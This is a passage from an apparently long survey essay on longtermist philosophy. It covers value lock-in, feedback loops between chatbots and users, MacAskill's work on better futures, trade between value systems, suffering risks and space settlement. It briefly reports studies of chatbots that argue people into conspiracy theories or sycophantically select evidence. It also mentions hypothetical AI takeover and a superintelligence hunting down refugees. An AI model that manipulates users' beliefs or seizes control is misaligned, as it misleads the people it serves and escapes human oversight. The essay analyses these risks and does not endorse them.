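The forces that upset past regimes, such as death, new technology and foreign armies, may not operate forever. Nothing in politics has lasted a million years, and many people see history's constant change as evidence that nothing will. MacAskill replies with the example of a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always leaves the ball in one slot.

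Finnveden and colleagues also argue that lock-in becomes more likely over time. If a society has a 0.1% chance each year of entering a state that it never leaves, it has a 63% chance of doing so within 1,000 years and a 99% chance within 5,000. This reasoning holds only if the state is permanent. If the society also had a 0.1% chance each year of leaving, it would spend about half its time in such states, staying an average of 1,000 years each time. The argument therefore can't show that lock-in is possible, but it suggests that lock-in is likely if it's possible and nobody acts to prevent it.

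Immortal rulers might also change their minds, perhaps becoming kinder or bored after 1,000 years in power. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which suggests that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer. Most dictators must therefore lose power for other reasons, though AI could remove some of those too. Finnveden and colleagues also accept that almost nobody may want to set up an institution whose goal they could never revise.

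MacAskill is less hopeful about dictators, because they don't have to justify themselves to anyone or listen to opposing arguments. He also thinks the people who win power struggles are unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic. How much this matters in the long run depends partly on whether different rulers would arrive at the same values if they did reflect.

Formation Research, which studies lock-in, accepts that error correction could make a bad digital regime last. To make such regimes less stable, it suggests adding random noise to AI systems, building in an expiry date or restarting them regularly. Noise and expiry dates might work if the designers included them early and the AI couldn't remove them. Restarts could backfire, because returning an AI to its original values is how Finnveden and colleagues would prevent drift. A restart would help only if it interrupted the AI's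 control long enough for someone else to act.

Holden Karnofsky, a proponent of the lock-in argument, calls his own earlier discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in “most important century”* and says he is "far from confident" in the reasoning. He thinks technology could plausibly remove most sources of change within a society, including ageing, the turnover of generations and natural disasters. Competition between societies is harder to remove, since even a government with total control at home could face an attack from outside. Hanson had pressed him on this point.

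Karnofsky replies that competition could end if one power won, if the leading powers divided up the galaxy, or if attack became too difficult. If competition continued, the result might still be predictable, as in Bostrom's scenario of minds that do nothing but work. The third possibility is a future that stays open, which Karnofsky suspects people might have to protect deliberately, with measures to prevent both lock-in and unrestrained competition. This is a good reason not to treat lock-in and drift as the only options, though keeping the future open may itself require a lasting institution.

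### Feedback between AI and its users

Beliefs could also become entrenched without anyone planning it. AI models learn from what people write, people learn from the models, and later models learn from those people. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe this loop with a model in which many users consult one AI. Each user treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly reflects what that user told it. The user therefore counts the same evidence twice, and the AI then learns from the user's exaggerated confidence. The group is certain to settle on a false belief when

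(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where N − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ is the weight that the AI gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ is the weight that each user gives to the AI's. Above this threshold, the echo grows faster than new evidence can correct it. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. The model leaves out conversations between users, and also any knowledge that the AI gets from elsewhere, which could pull the group back towards the truth.

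Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations with 100 AI agents, whose opinions on four controversial topics came from a Reddit forum. The agents repeatedly consulted another AI that could see all their opinions, and on every topic their opinions eventually clustered near one extreme. But AI agents may be poor substitutes for people. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared six models with 391 British participants who had read Reddit comments. All six models took neutral positions too often, and changed position more frequently than the humans but by smaller amounts.

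Real conversations gave mixed results. Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 ChatGPT conversations by 167,000 users over a year. In messages about morality, politics or religion, the variety of ideas turned downwards after each of three switches to a new model version. Over the whole period, though, it fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. Among the heaviest users, followed individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers don't know what caused the drops. A narrower range of ideas that people raise with a chatbot is also very far from a society whose values can never change.

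Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, look at personal assistants instead. In their model, circumstances keep changing, and people's values have to change with them. Each assistant has a picture of its user's values, which is always slightly out of date, and pulls the user towards it. If circumstances change steadily, the user ends up lagging behind by

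(α + λ) ÷ (λ × w)

steps, where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly it updates its picture, and w is how quickly the user learns from circumstances. With λ at 0.1 and w at 0.05, a user whom the assistant doesn't influence lags by 20 steps. The lag grows to 40 steps when α is 0.1, and to 120 when α is 0.5. A faster assistant helps a lot, since raising λ to 0.5 brings the lag back down to 40.

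That is a delay rather than a lock-in. The simulations of sudden change are more worrying. After a large shock, people with weak assistants adapted quickly, while those with strong ones stayed badly adapted and kept using the assistants, which still agreed with them. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". The result follows quite directly from their assumption that every assistant pulls its user towards the past. A real assistant might introduce people to new ideas, and values that suit the circumstances aren't always good.

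There is better evidence for the part of the loop in which AI influences people. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot argued for or against it. The chatbot could persuade them that the theory was true. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains that even a perfectly rational person will become too confident if a chatbot selects examples that fit their guess and they believe the examples are a fair sample.

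Training may weaken the loop. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026), researchers trained models to keep track of where reports came from. They then simulated three rounds in which people repeated an AI's claims without adding evidence, and repeated them more when the AI was more confident. The training reduced drift and related errors by about 65% to 91% on average. This addresses the double counting in Qiu's model, though only in a short simulation.

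Nobody has yet followed the full loop in real life, from models to people and back into the next models. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes its long-run effects as unknown. One obstacle to studying them is that there may soon be no comparison group that AI hasn't influenced. For now, it seems plausible that this feedback could make societies more uniform and slower to correct their mistakes, but it is much less likely to cause permanent lock-in than an institution that deliberately defends itself.

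### When permanence would be welcome

Many people would like some things never to change, and might want a permanent ban on slavery or on weapons that could destroy civilisation. A weapons ban with a 0.1% chance of failing each year would probably fail within 1,000 years, and a single failure could end civilisation. Finnveden and colleagues add that people may need some lasting protection against lock-in itself, because a society open to every change could also become a permanent tyranny.

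They suggest making an institution stable against all changes except those that people endorse, such as through voting or moral reflection. For example, AI could guarantee that elections take place and that the losers leave office, without deciding who wins. People could also start with a few protections and add others over centuries, as they became surer of what they wanted.

But an AI strong enough to enforce elections everywhere would also be strong enough to cancel them, so much would depend on who wrote its instructions and who could amend them. Caplan doubts that the world should take this risk. In the 2008 post, he warns that exaggerated fears of doomsday could lead countries to form a world government that might be more dangerous than the threat it was meant to prevent. His warning applies most to plans that give one body control of everything. A treaty that bans a few weapons and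 leaves countries otherwise independent would carry much less of that risk, though it would be easier to break.

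## Futures that survive but fall far short of the best, or are worse than none

A civilisation could escape extinction, takeover and tyranny and still achieve only a small part of what it could have. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, argues that this shortfall is a bigger problem than the danger of not surviving. His model has only two numbers:

expected value = S × F

The model calculates the expected value of the future as S × F, where S is the probability that humanity gets through this century without an existential catastrophe, and F is how good the future would then be, as a share of the best future humanity could feasibly reach. MacAskill illustrates it with 80% for S and 10% for F, which are close to his own views and give an expected value of 8% of the best. Making survival certain would raise that to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good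 as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much.

The ratio falls quickly if surviving futures are better than MacAskill expects. With S fixed at 80%:

| F | Expected value now | Gain from certain survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.4 |

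The two gains are equal when S equals F. Someone who accepts MacAskill's 10% for F but gives humanity a 5% chance of surviving should think survival is the bigger problem, by about two to one.

*The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a Forethought supplement by MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell, adds that worlds saved from catastrophe may be worse than average. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and an F of 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and an F of 1%. The average risk is still 20% and the average F is still 10%. But if someone's work prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world was badly run, so the future they saved has an average F of only 1.9%.

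This doesn't show that improving F is the better use of anyone's time, because nobody can simply set F to 100%. With a ratio of 36, the two kinds of work are equally worthwhile if cutting the risk of catastrophe by 1% is 36 times easier than cutting the shortfall in quality by 1%, which is quite possible. One country can stockpile protective equipment on its own, while rules about the rights of AIs or the ownership of space need many governments to agree. MacAskill considers this difference in difficulty the strongest objection to his view, and claims only that the two kinds of work are roughly comparable.

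Improvements in the quality of the future might also fade. In a 2025 online debate, Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen said that extinction is permanent, while better values and institutions seem likely to fade unless something locks them in. MacAskill replied that he thinks lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely.

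### How a wonderful world could miss most of its value

The case for a low F comes mainly from Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse. They use "eutopia" for a future at least 90% as good as the best feasible one, and "mostly great" for one at least 50% as good. They ask whether a civilisation that wasn't specifically aiming for such a future would probably reach it anyway.

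History is discouraging, because most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or savage punishments, and often not even the victims could see that these things were wrong. People today may be making similar mistakes. Factory farms keep tens of billions of animals in misery every year, and this suffering may outweigh most of the gains in human wellbeing. People who don't care about farm animals can probably find other examples. Opponents of abortion regard the more than 70 million abortions a year as killings, and many religious people believe that most of the world follows the wrong faith.

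Wealth and freedom might not fix most of this. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live very happy lives, do almost anything they like without harming others, and settle disputes by bargaining instead of war. Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and machines suffer very little. They look for mistakes that such a society could make without anyone noticing.

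Digital minds are the clearest case. Suppose there are 100 of them for every person, and that every life, digital or biological, could be worth 10 units. If every human life reaches 10 units but the law treats digital minds as property and their lives are worth only 1 unit each, the society achieves about 11% of its possible value. If their lives are slightly bad, at −1 unit each, the society is worse than nothing, even though every human life in it is still worth 10 units. This could happen without cruelty, because the owners might sincerely believe that their software felt nothing, particularly if they had trained it never to complain.

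Giving digital minds full rights is also risky. They would have 99% of the votes and could end up with 99% of the resources. If they turned out to have no experiences, nearly all resources would go to machines that couldn't enjoy them.

A future could fall far short of the best in many other ways. A future full of blissful minds without friendship or knowledge would be close to perfect if only experience matters, but nearly worthless if experience alone isn't enough. People might ban the most valuable things in life as unnatural, or fill the world with copies of a single excellent life. In each case, thoughtful people disagree about whether the mistake would be to do this or to avoid it.

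One mistake can ruin so much if value works like a product rather than a sum, as Yudkowsky's argument about fragile values also assumed. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine several independent factors, each equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, and multiply them. With N factors, the average result is

(1/2)^N

With five factors, this is about 3%. A future better than three-quarters of the others scores only 3.4%, while one in a thousand scores 48% or more.

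The result depends heavily on the assumption that the five factors are independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well might also be wise about population and punishment. If all five factors always had the same score, the average value would be about 17% instead of 3%. The real figure is presumably somewhere in between. The model also leaves out negative scores, so it may be too optimistic in that respect.

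### Theories of value that are hard to satisfy

Moorhouse and MacAskill also compare whole theories of value by how many likely futures would be mostly great under each. They call a theory "easygoing" if many would be and "fussy" if very few would be.

Total utilitarianism is fussy because it makes value proportional to the resources that people turn into wellbeing. Civilisation could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so filling only the Milky Way with happy people would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. To achieve most of the possible value, if some experiences are far better than others, people would also have to find the kind of mind that produces the most wellbeing per unit of energy, and then make almost nothing else.

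A theory with an upper limit on value looks more relaxed, but much depends on how the limit works:

- If the limit applies to the whole universe, which probably contains many alien civilisations, then humanity's contribution is tiny by comparison. A small enough piece of any smooth curve is nearly straight, so in practice value is again proportional to resources.
- If the limit applies to humanity's own contribution, with separate limits for good and bad things, a very small amount of suffering can spoil everything. Suppose one happy solar system gets halfway to the upper limit and one miserable solar system gets halfway to an equal lower limit. A civilisation with 10²² stars, all of them happy except one, then scores at most 1 − 0.5.
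- If people subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, many futures count as mostly great. But a million galaxies of misery, balanced exactly by enough galaxies of joy, would go from worthless to mostly great if someone added a single happy solar system.

So only the last kind of theory is easygoing, and Moorhouse and MacAskill find it rather implausible.

The way they measure value makes their conclusion harder to accept. If a common-sense utopia is worth 10% of the best feasible future, then an 11% chance of the best future and an 89% chance of extinction counts as better than having the utopia for certain. Very few people would take that gamble, and those who wouldn't seem to be using a higher F. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill said it seems problematic to prefer a 10% chance of a utopia 20 times the size, with extinction otherwise, to the ordinary utopia for certain.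 He called the whole subject "a mess" and thinks the alternatives have serious problems too.

A low F can also sound worse than it is. Moorhouse pointed out in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that a future worth one hundred-thousandth of the best could still be far better than today's world, and all the joy in it would be real.

### Would people agree after thinking it over?

People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Hardly any arrangement of metal will fly, yet people have built many aeroplanes. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, asks whether most people with power would come to hold the right values and care enough to act on them.

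People already agree about a lot, including the value of health, wealth and freedom. These are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may not last once everyone has plenty of them. Someone who wants as much pleasure as possible and someone who wants to achieve difficult things both need a working heart. With advanced technology, the first might choose unchanging bliss, which the second would consider a wasted life. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions and are still close together after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles.

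Past moral progress isn't a very reliable guide either. Many victims of injustice won better treatment by protesting and striking, which chickens can't do and digital minds might never want to do. Modern people's approval of modern values is also weak evidence of moral progress, as Carlsmith pointed out in reply to Hanson.

Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, which would remove many disagreements, but people might not listen to them. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to achieve their goals rather than whether those goals are wrong. People might also reject the conclusions that a wiser version of themselves would reach after a million years of thought, because that version would seem like a stranger.

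Greater wealth might lead people to give more, since even a slightly altruistic person who has everything they want for themselves may give the rest away. But billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their $16 trillion would earn at a 5% return. Some selfish desires also have no limit, such as wanting to own more galaxies than anyone else.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument against convergence depends on whether there are moral facts that hold no matter what anyone thinks. If there are, the truth may be so strange that people who learned it wouldn't want to act on it, or would avoid learning it. If there aren't, nothing would lead people with different starting points to the same answer. Even two committed hedonists would have to agree on which of countless possible experiences is best. This seems right if as few futures come close to the best as they think,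 but if more do, partial agreement would be worth much more.

MacAskill has revised his estimate of the expected value of a surviving future because of these considerations. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he put it at less than 1% of the value of the best future. He raised it to nearly 10% after hearing some of the arguments about convergence and trade, and later settled on 5% to 10%.

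If people's values never converge, then from each person's perspective only their own values would make the future good. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't think everyone should therefore grab as much power as possible, because one person can gain so little. Someone with a billionth of the world's power who increased it a hundredfold might add a millionth of the value that total control would bring. If values do converge, raising F by about one ten-thousandth of a percentage point would do roughly as much good, and they think one person's career could raise it by more.

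### Trade between value systems

People with different values could still do well by trading. If most people wanted a common-sense utopia and a minority wanted to maximise total wellbeing, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy. Each side would get nearly everything it wanted. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this kind of deal is the most likely way to reach a mostly great future.

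Groups with conflicting values can also trade instead of fighting. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* describes a contest between animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering of wild animals, and deep ecologists, who want to preserve nature. If each side has a 50% chance of total victory, and values that victory at 100, fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. Instead, the welfarists could remove most of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and keep some of every kind for diversity. If both sides consider this 60% as good as winning, each gets 60 for certain.

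Similar values can make a bargain harder. Two religions that both want to fill the universe with temples, but to different gods, have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. The same is true of two groups that each want to turn every galaxy into their favourite kind of mind. In a bargain like this, people with the right values who started with 1% of the resources might end up with little more than 1% of the possible value.

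Trade also requires someone to bargain for the right values. A small ruling group is less likely to include such a person than a large and varied population. But under majority rule, most people might ban something they barely care about, even if a minority values it above everything else.

### The long reflection

Some longtermists think humanity should postpone its biggest irreversible choices until people have had time to work out what they want. Under one such plan, Ord's "Long Reflection", once existential risk was low, people would debate the alternatives for as long as necessary before deciding what to do with the future. Ordinary life and progress would continue in the meantime.

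MacAskill treats the long reflection as one possible form of what he calls "viatopia", a state from which society can steer itself towards a near-best future. In a viatopia, existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions carefully. People could work towards viatopia without knowing what the best future looks like.

It also partly answers an objection in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* to the essays' picture of eutopia as a small island that a ship is trying to reach. A reader asked why, if the ship will probably miss the island, people shouldn't concentrate on improving the ship and steering it towards better waters. MacAskill's priorities for the present are mostly ways of improving the ship.

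The order of Ord's steps matters because a catastrophe could happen while humanity is still reflecting. Suppose that reflecting for 1,000 years would raise F from 10% to 30%. If the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a year, humanity has a 37% chance of surviving that long, so the expected value is about 11%, barely better than deciding immediately. At 0.01% a year, the chance of survival is 90% and the expected value is 27%.

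Hanson called the long reflection a "crazy bad idea" in 2021. Someone would have to stop impatient groups from acting first, which might require a world government, and that government might never give up power. Reflection could also leave people further apart in their views than when they started, like Moorhouse and MacAskill's walkers. It would still be useful if it gave them time to discover which deals they could make. But they would need to divide power fairly before they knew the answers, and someone would have to enforce whatever they agreed.

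### Is it enough to avoid catastrophe?

Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, takes no account of how good a surviving future would be. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, published in January 2026, MacAskill and Assadi argue that the rule depends on an assumption they call Dichotomy. Under Dichotomy, futures fall into two clusters, one near zero and one at some high value, with very little in between, and no action could move a future out of those clusters. If this were true, preventing catastrophe would be the only thing worth doing for the long run.

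Bostrom said the idea of existential risk is most useful if likely futures "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories". MacAskill and Assadi consider three reasons to think they do.

A decent civilisation might never become an excellent one. An immortal dictator, for example, could learn what was good and not care, or refuse to hear any argument that might change his mind, and it's hard to see what would force him to improve. Bostrom has suggested something like the opposite view, that any decent civilisation eventually becomes excellent. The paper compares this to gravity, which captures any object that comes close enough to a planet. If a civilisation that could achieve 1% of the possible value would almost always go on to achieve 90%, there would be few mediocre futures.

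Another possibility is that value has a fairly low upper limit, so that most surviving civilisations get close to it. The limit would still have to be well above the value of today's world. Even if there is a limit on how good the future can be, there may be no limit on how bad it can be. In that case, making a terrible future somewhat less terrible could matter more than anything else.

The remaining argument is that the best use of resources may be more than 1,000 times better than almost any other likely use. MacAskill and Assadi call the best thing to make "valorium". A civilisation that didn't make it would be worth almost nothing compared with one that did. There is some evidence of very large differences between experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and in one survey more than half of people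 rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

But people may not really believe in a factor of 1,000. Most would probably choose ten years that feel as good as the best moments of their lives over three days of the best possible experience followed by nearly ten years of feeling neutral. Yet the three days would be worth more if the best possible experience were more than about 1,200 times better than those moments. People might just be unable to imagine what they were giving up. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic.

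They argue that Dichotomy would probably fail even if valorium existed, because different groups may control different parts of the universe. If the groups that make valorium hold 30% of the resources, the future is worth about 30% of the best, and any other percentage is possible too. One objection is that the differences would average out across thousands of independent groups. With 10,000 groups, each with a 30% chance of making valorium, nearly every surviving future would be worth between 29% and 31% of the best, so futures would cluster at zero and near 30%. But Dichotomy also requires that nobody can move the upper cluster, and better education or fairer institutions might move it by raising each group's chance to 40%.

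Maxipok could also be right if only existential catastrophes had lasting effects. MacAskill and Assadi reply that lock-in could make many other things last. They add that if only extinction had lasting effects, the sensible rule would be to protect civilisation's survival in any form, and preventing AI takeover would no longer be a priority, because the AIs would survive.

In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt thinks critics of Maxipok are arguing against too strong a claim. He says Maxipok is a heuristic, so calling it false is a kind of category mistake, and it should be judged by how often it is good advice compared with other rules people might follow. He also finds a weaker version of Dichotomy more plausible, in which most lock-ins that make the future worse leave it less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. Those lock-ins would be existential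 catastrophes, so following Maxipok would already mean trying to prevent them.

Suppose there are ten equally likely ways to lock in a worse future. Eight of them leave 5% of the value and two leave 70%. The eight account for 760 of the 820 percentage points lost, or 93%, so Maxipok would still be a very good rule even if it ignored the other two. With two severe lock-ins and eight milder ones, it would ignore 56% of the loss.

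Part of this dispute is about words. In MacAskill and Trammell's model, a future counts as a catastrophe only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, on a scale where the best feasible future is 100%. A civilisation stuck at 5% has survived, and work to prevent that outcome counts as work on flourishing. Cotton-Barratt would call getting stuck at 5% an existential catastrophe if the future would otherwise have been much better. They could agree about what to do and still disagree about whether that work is an alternative to reducing existential risk.

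Cotton-Barratt also makes the practical objection that showing some actions are better than those Maxipok recommends doesn't tell anyone how to find them. MacAskill and Assadi suggest looking for "grand challenges", events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Their examples include the rights of digital beings and the first global institutions. Maxipok, the simpler rule, still has a real advantage, because governments with different values can agree not to destroy the world much more easily than they can agree on what makes a civilisation good. But that advantage is limited, since, as a comment on Forethought's *Against Maxipok* points out, people don't even know whether slowing AI down would reduce existential risk or increase it.

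### Futures worse than extinction

Moorhouse explained in the discussion thread that the *Better Futures* essays leave out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because such futures are very unlikely. Other researchers concentrate on negative futures, including s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed on Earth. Such suffering could make humanity's survival worse than its extinction.

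Much of the suffering could come from indifference. People slaughter more than 70 billion farmed land animals a year, mostly because they want cheap meat, not because they want animals to suffer. A civilisation could make a similar mistake on a much larger scale if it used trillions of digital workers, or ran detailed simulations of wars or evolution, without asking whether the workers or simulated creatures could feel pain. People might also spread wild animals to other planets out of love for nature, with little thought for how many would starve.

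Cruelty would probably be rarer but worse. A ruler might torture enemies for pleasure, or believe that sinners deserve to suffer forever. Death ends such punishments today, but it would not if the ruler could keep his victims' minds running on a computer.

Conflict could produce extreme suffering that nobody wanted. *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of Bob, who cares about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over his resources. If he refuses, she may carry out the threat to show she is serious. If he gives in, he has less to spend on helping animals, and others learn that threatening him works. People with good values are especially vulnerable, because they care about more victims and may be unwilling to make threats themselves.

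Tobias Baumann, who researches s-risks, has suggested giving an AI a harmless "surrogate goal" to draw such threats away. For example, the AI might care as much about preventing someone from making a meaningless object as about preventing torture. A blackmailer could then threaten to make the object instead, and nobody would suffer if they carried out the threat. The idea works only if blackmailers believe that the AI really has this goal and if it doesn't encourage them to make more threats. Little public research exists on such threats, partly because spreading the ideas could make them more common.

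Advanced technology could also make suffering easier to avoid. A rich civilisation could grow meat without animals and build workers that don't feel pain, and minds with control over their own lives could refuse to go on suffering. These are good reasons to expect most people in a free society to live well, but such options would do little to protect anyone whose owner won't let them leave.

How much all this matters depends on how much weight suffering should get compared with happiness. MacAskill's own estimate is that suffering should count for somewhere around 4 to 10 times as much. If a civilisation spends a share b of its resources on creating suffering and the rest on creating happiness, equally efficiently, it is worse than nothing when

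b > 1 ÷ (1 + w)

where w is the weight on suffering. With equal weights, suffering would have to take up half of all resources. At a weight of 4 the threshold is 20%, at 10 it is about 9%, and at 1,000 it is about 0.1%.

The extra weight given to suffering can change which danger takes priority. Suppose there is an 80% chance of survival. Of the surviving futures, 99% are decent but mediocre, worth 10 on a scale where the best is 100. The other 1% are hellish, worth −100 before suffering is given any extra weight.

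| Weight on suffering | Average value of a surviving future | Gain from cutting extinction risk by 1 point | Gain from cutting the hellish share from 1% to 0.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10 | −0.1 | −0.001 | 0.81 |
| 100 | −90.1 | −0.90 | 8.0 |

With equal weights, both kinds of work do the same amount of good. At a weight of 10, preventing extinction does almost no long-run good or harm, and at 100 it does harm. A dictatorship with powerful AI or a war between AIs would then be a much greater danger than a pandemic that killed everyone. An AI with almost the right goals could also be worse than one with completely alien goals, because an AI whose goal is to make paperclips has little reason to create feeling minds and mistreat them.

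On some theories of value, even a tiny risk of an extremely bad future outweighs all the good that survival could bring. MacAskill and Assadi calculate that if goodness has an upper limit but badness has none, and one happy solar system already comes close to that limit, then human survival has negative expected value unless the chance of the worst possible future is below about one in 10²². Nobody can estimate a probability that small. This seems a better reason to distrust the theory, or at least the calculation, than to hope for extinction.

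Giving priority to preventing suffering doesn't commit anyone to promoting extinction. Killing everyone would be a terrible wrong on almost any moral view, and an attempt would make enemies of people who might otherwise help to prevent suffering. The attempt might also fail and leave a brutal world behind, or clear the way for another species or an AI that behaved worse. Researchers who work on s-risks therefore generally look for measures that people with other values can support, such as preventing wars between AI systems, protecting digital minds from abuse and keeping sadistic people out of power.

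MacAskill suspects that making good futures better is usually a higher priority than preventing s-risks, though he is far from certain. He expects missed opportunities for happiness to be more common than deliberately created suffering. He also notes that many people concerned about s-risks have found them so hard to reduce that they now consider themselves "clueless". That is a serious practical problem, but much of the work on flourishing shares it. Preventing torture at least has the advantage that almost everyone can recognise torture as bad, while people may never agree on what the best future would contain.

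## What settlement of space changes

Almost all the energy and raw material within reach of an advanced civilisation lies beyond Earth, which orbits one of the Milky Way's hundreds of billions of stars. A civilisation that spread through space could create far more happiness or suffering than one that stayed on Earth, and it might become much harder to destroy. The first groups to leave could also have a lasting influence on everything that followed.

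### How it could happen

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) work out how a civilisation could use the resources of a single solar system to start settling every galaxy within reach. They allow only technology compatible with known physics, and assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and automate any task.

The project would take Mercury apart to build a Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors that captures much of the sun's light. It begins with a square kilometre of solar panels on the planet. Machines use the power to mine rock and metal, make them into mirrors and launch the mirrors into orbit around the sun, where they collect more power for mining. Each batch takes five years to make and put in place. Because each batch powers a bigger one, the machines would take the whole planet apart in about 31 years, removing most of the mass in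 the last four.

Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that can build copies of itself and other equipment from the raw materials of an asteroid. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a replicator weighs 30 grams, including the AI that runs it. A replicator could plausibly be this small, since an acorn can weigh a gram and still grow into a tree that makes more acorns. Its memory could also be light enough, because all the world's data at the time would have fitted into about three grams at the density of DNA. They also consider a 500-tonne replicator, the weight of a cautious design from 1980.

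Magnetic guns or lasers powered by the swarm would launch the probes, which would need fuel only for slowing down. After landing, a replicator would build a new swarm and send probes to the other stars in its galaxy. Earlier proposals usually had settlers moving from star to star. If probes go straight to their targets instead, two or three generations of them could reach nearly every star.

| How the probe brakes | Speed, as a share of lightspeed | Launch mass | Galaxies within reach | Energy of all the probes (joules) | Time to collect it, 30-gram replicator | Time to collect it, 500-tonne replicator |
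|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 1.1 × 10²⁹ | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 1.4 × 10³⁰ | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 5.3 × 10²⁹ | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

Although the launches would be quick, a probe travelling at half the speed of light would take five million years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, and the most distant targets are billions of years away.

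The expansion of the universe is speeding up, which limits how many galaxies we can reach. Beyond a certain distance, galaxies are receding so fast that a probe launched today could never catch up with them, and this distance is shorter for slower probes. Every year of delay puts a few more galaxies out of reach, though Ord estimates the loss at only about one part in five billion per year.

Armstrong and Sandberg think their weakest assumptions are those about dust and rocket efficiency. At 99% of lightspeed, a grain of dust weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit as hard as a grenade, so they plan to send 40 probes to each galaxy in the hope that one survives. If dangerous dust were ten times as common, by their formula they would need more than 700 trillion probes for each of the most distant galaxies. Halving the efficiency of the fission engine would raise the mass of each probe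 from about 31 tonnes to nearly 10,000.

Nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock, so the figures of 31 years and six hours are not forecasts. But they make it hard to argue that a lack of energy would stop an advanced civilisation from expanding. A superintelligence might solve the engineering problems much sooner than people could.

### Protection against disasters

A self-sufficient settlement on another planet could survive a nuclear winter or an asteroid impact that killed everyone on Earth. If three settlements each had a 10% chance of dying out this century, and those risks were independent, the chance of losing all three would be 0.1%.

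Settlements give much less protection against a hostile superintelligence, because it could follow people wherever they went. If there is also a 1% chance of an attacker that can reach every settlement, the total risk is about 1.1%, and adding a fourth settlement would reduce it only to about 1.01%.

A head start would not help refugees from an AI much either. If they left at half the speed of light and the AI set off after them a century later at 99%, it would catch them in about another hundred years. Armstrong and Sandberg mention that refugees might escape by travelling towards a very distant galaxy, fast enough to be beyond reach before anyone worked out which way they had gone. To prevent this, a dominant group might fill the universe with "police probes" even if it had no other use for the space.

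Settlement of other stars will probably also come too late to help with the first superintelligence, since the replicators need advanced AI. People may be able to build a base on Mars sooner, but a superintelligence that could take over Earth would have little trouble reaching Mars.

### What staying at home would cost

How much humanity would lose by never leaving the solar system depends on one's theory of value. For a total utilitarian, it would lose nearly all the value it could have created, since the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10 trillion stars.

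The loss is much smaller if extra people matter less as the population grows. If each tenfold increase in population adds the same amount of value, ten billion people have 43% of the value of the 10²³ who could live in the supercluster with ten billion around each star. Someone who cares about average wellbeing, or who thinks that failing to create people harms nobody, might see no loss at all.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, calculated how much is lost by delaying the settlement of space, judged by total welfare. Each star could power about 10⁴² computer operations per second, and simulating a human mind might take 10¹⁷. The supercluster could therefore support 10³⁸ minds at a time. If each lives for a century, about 10²⁹ potential lives are lost for every second of delay. With only biological humans, ten billion per star, the loss is still more than ten trillion potential lives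 per second.

These numbers seem to make speed overwhelmingly important, but Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point, he argues, is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The longest delay worth accepting is

d = (Δp ÷ p) × T

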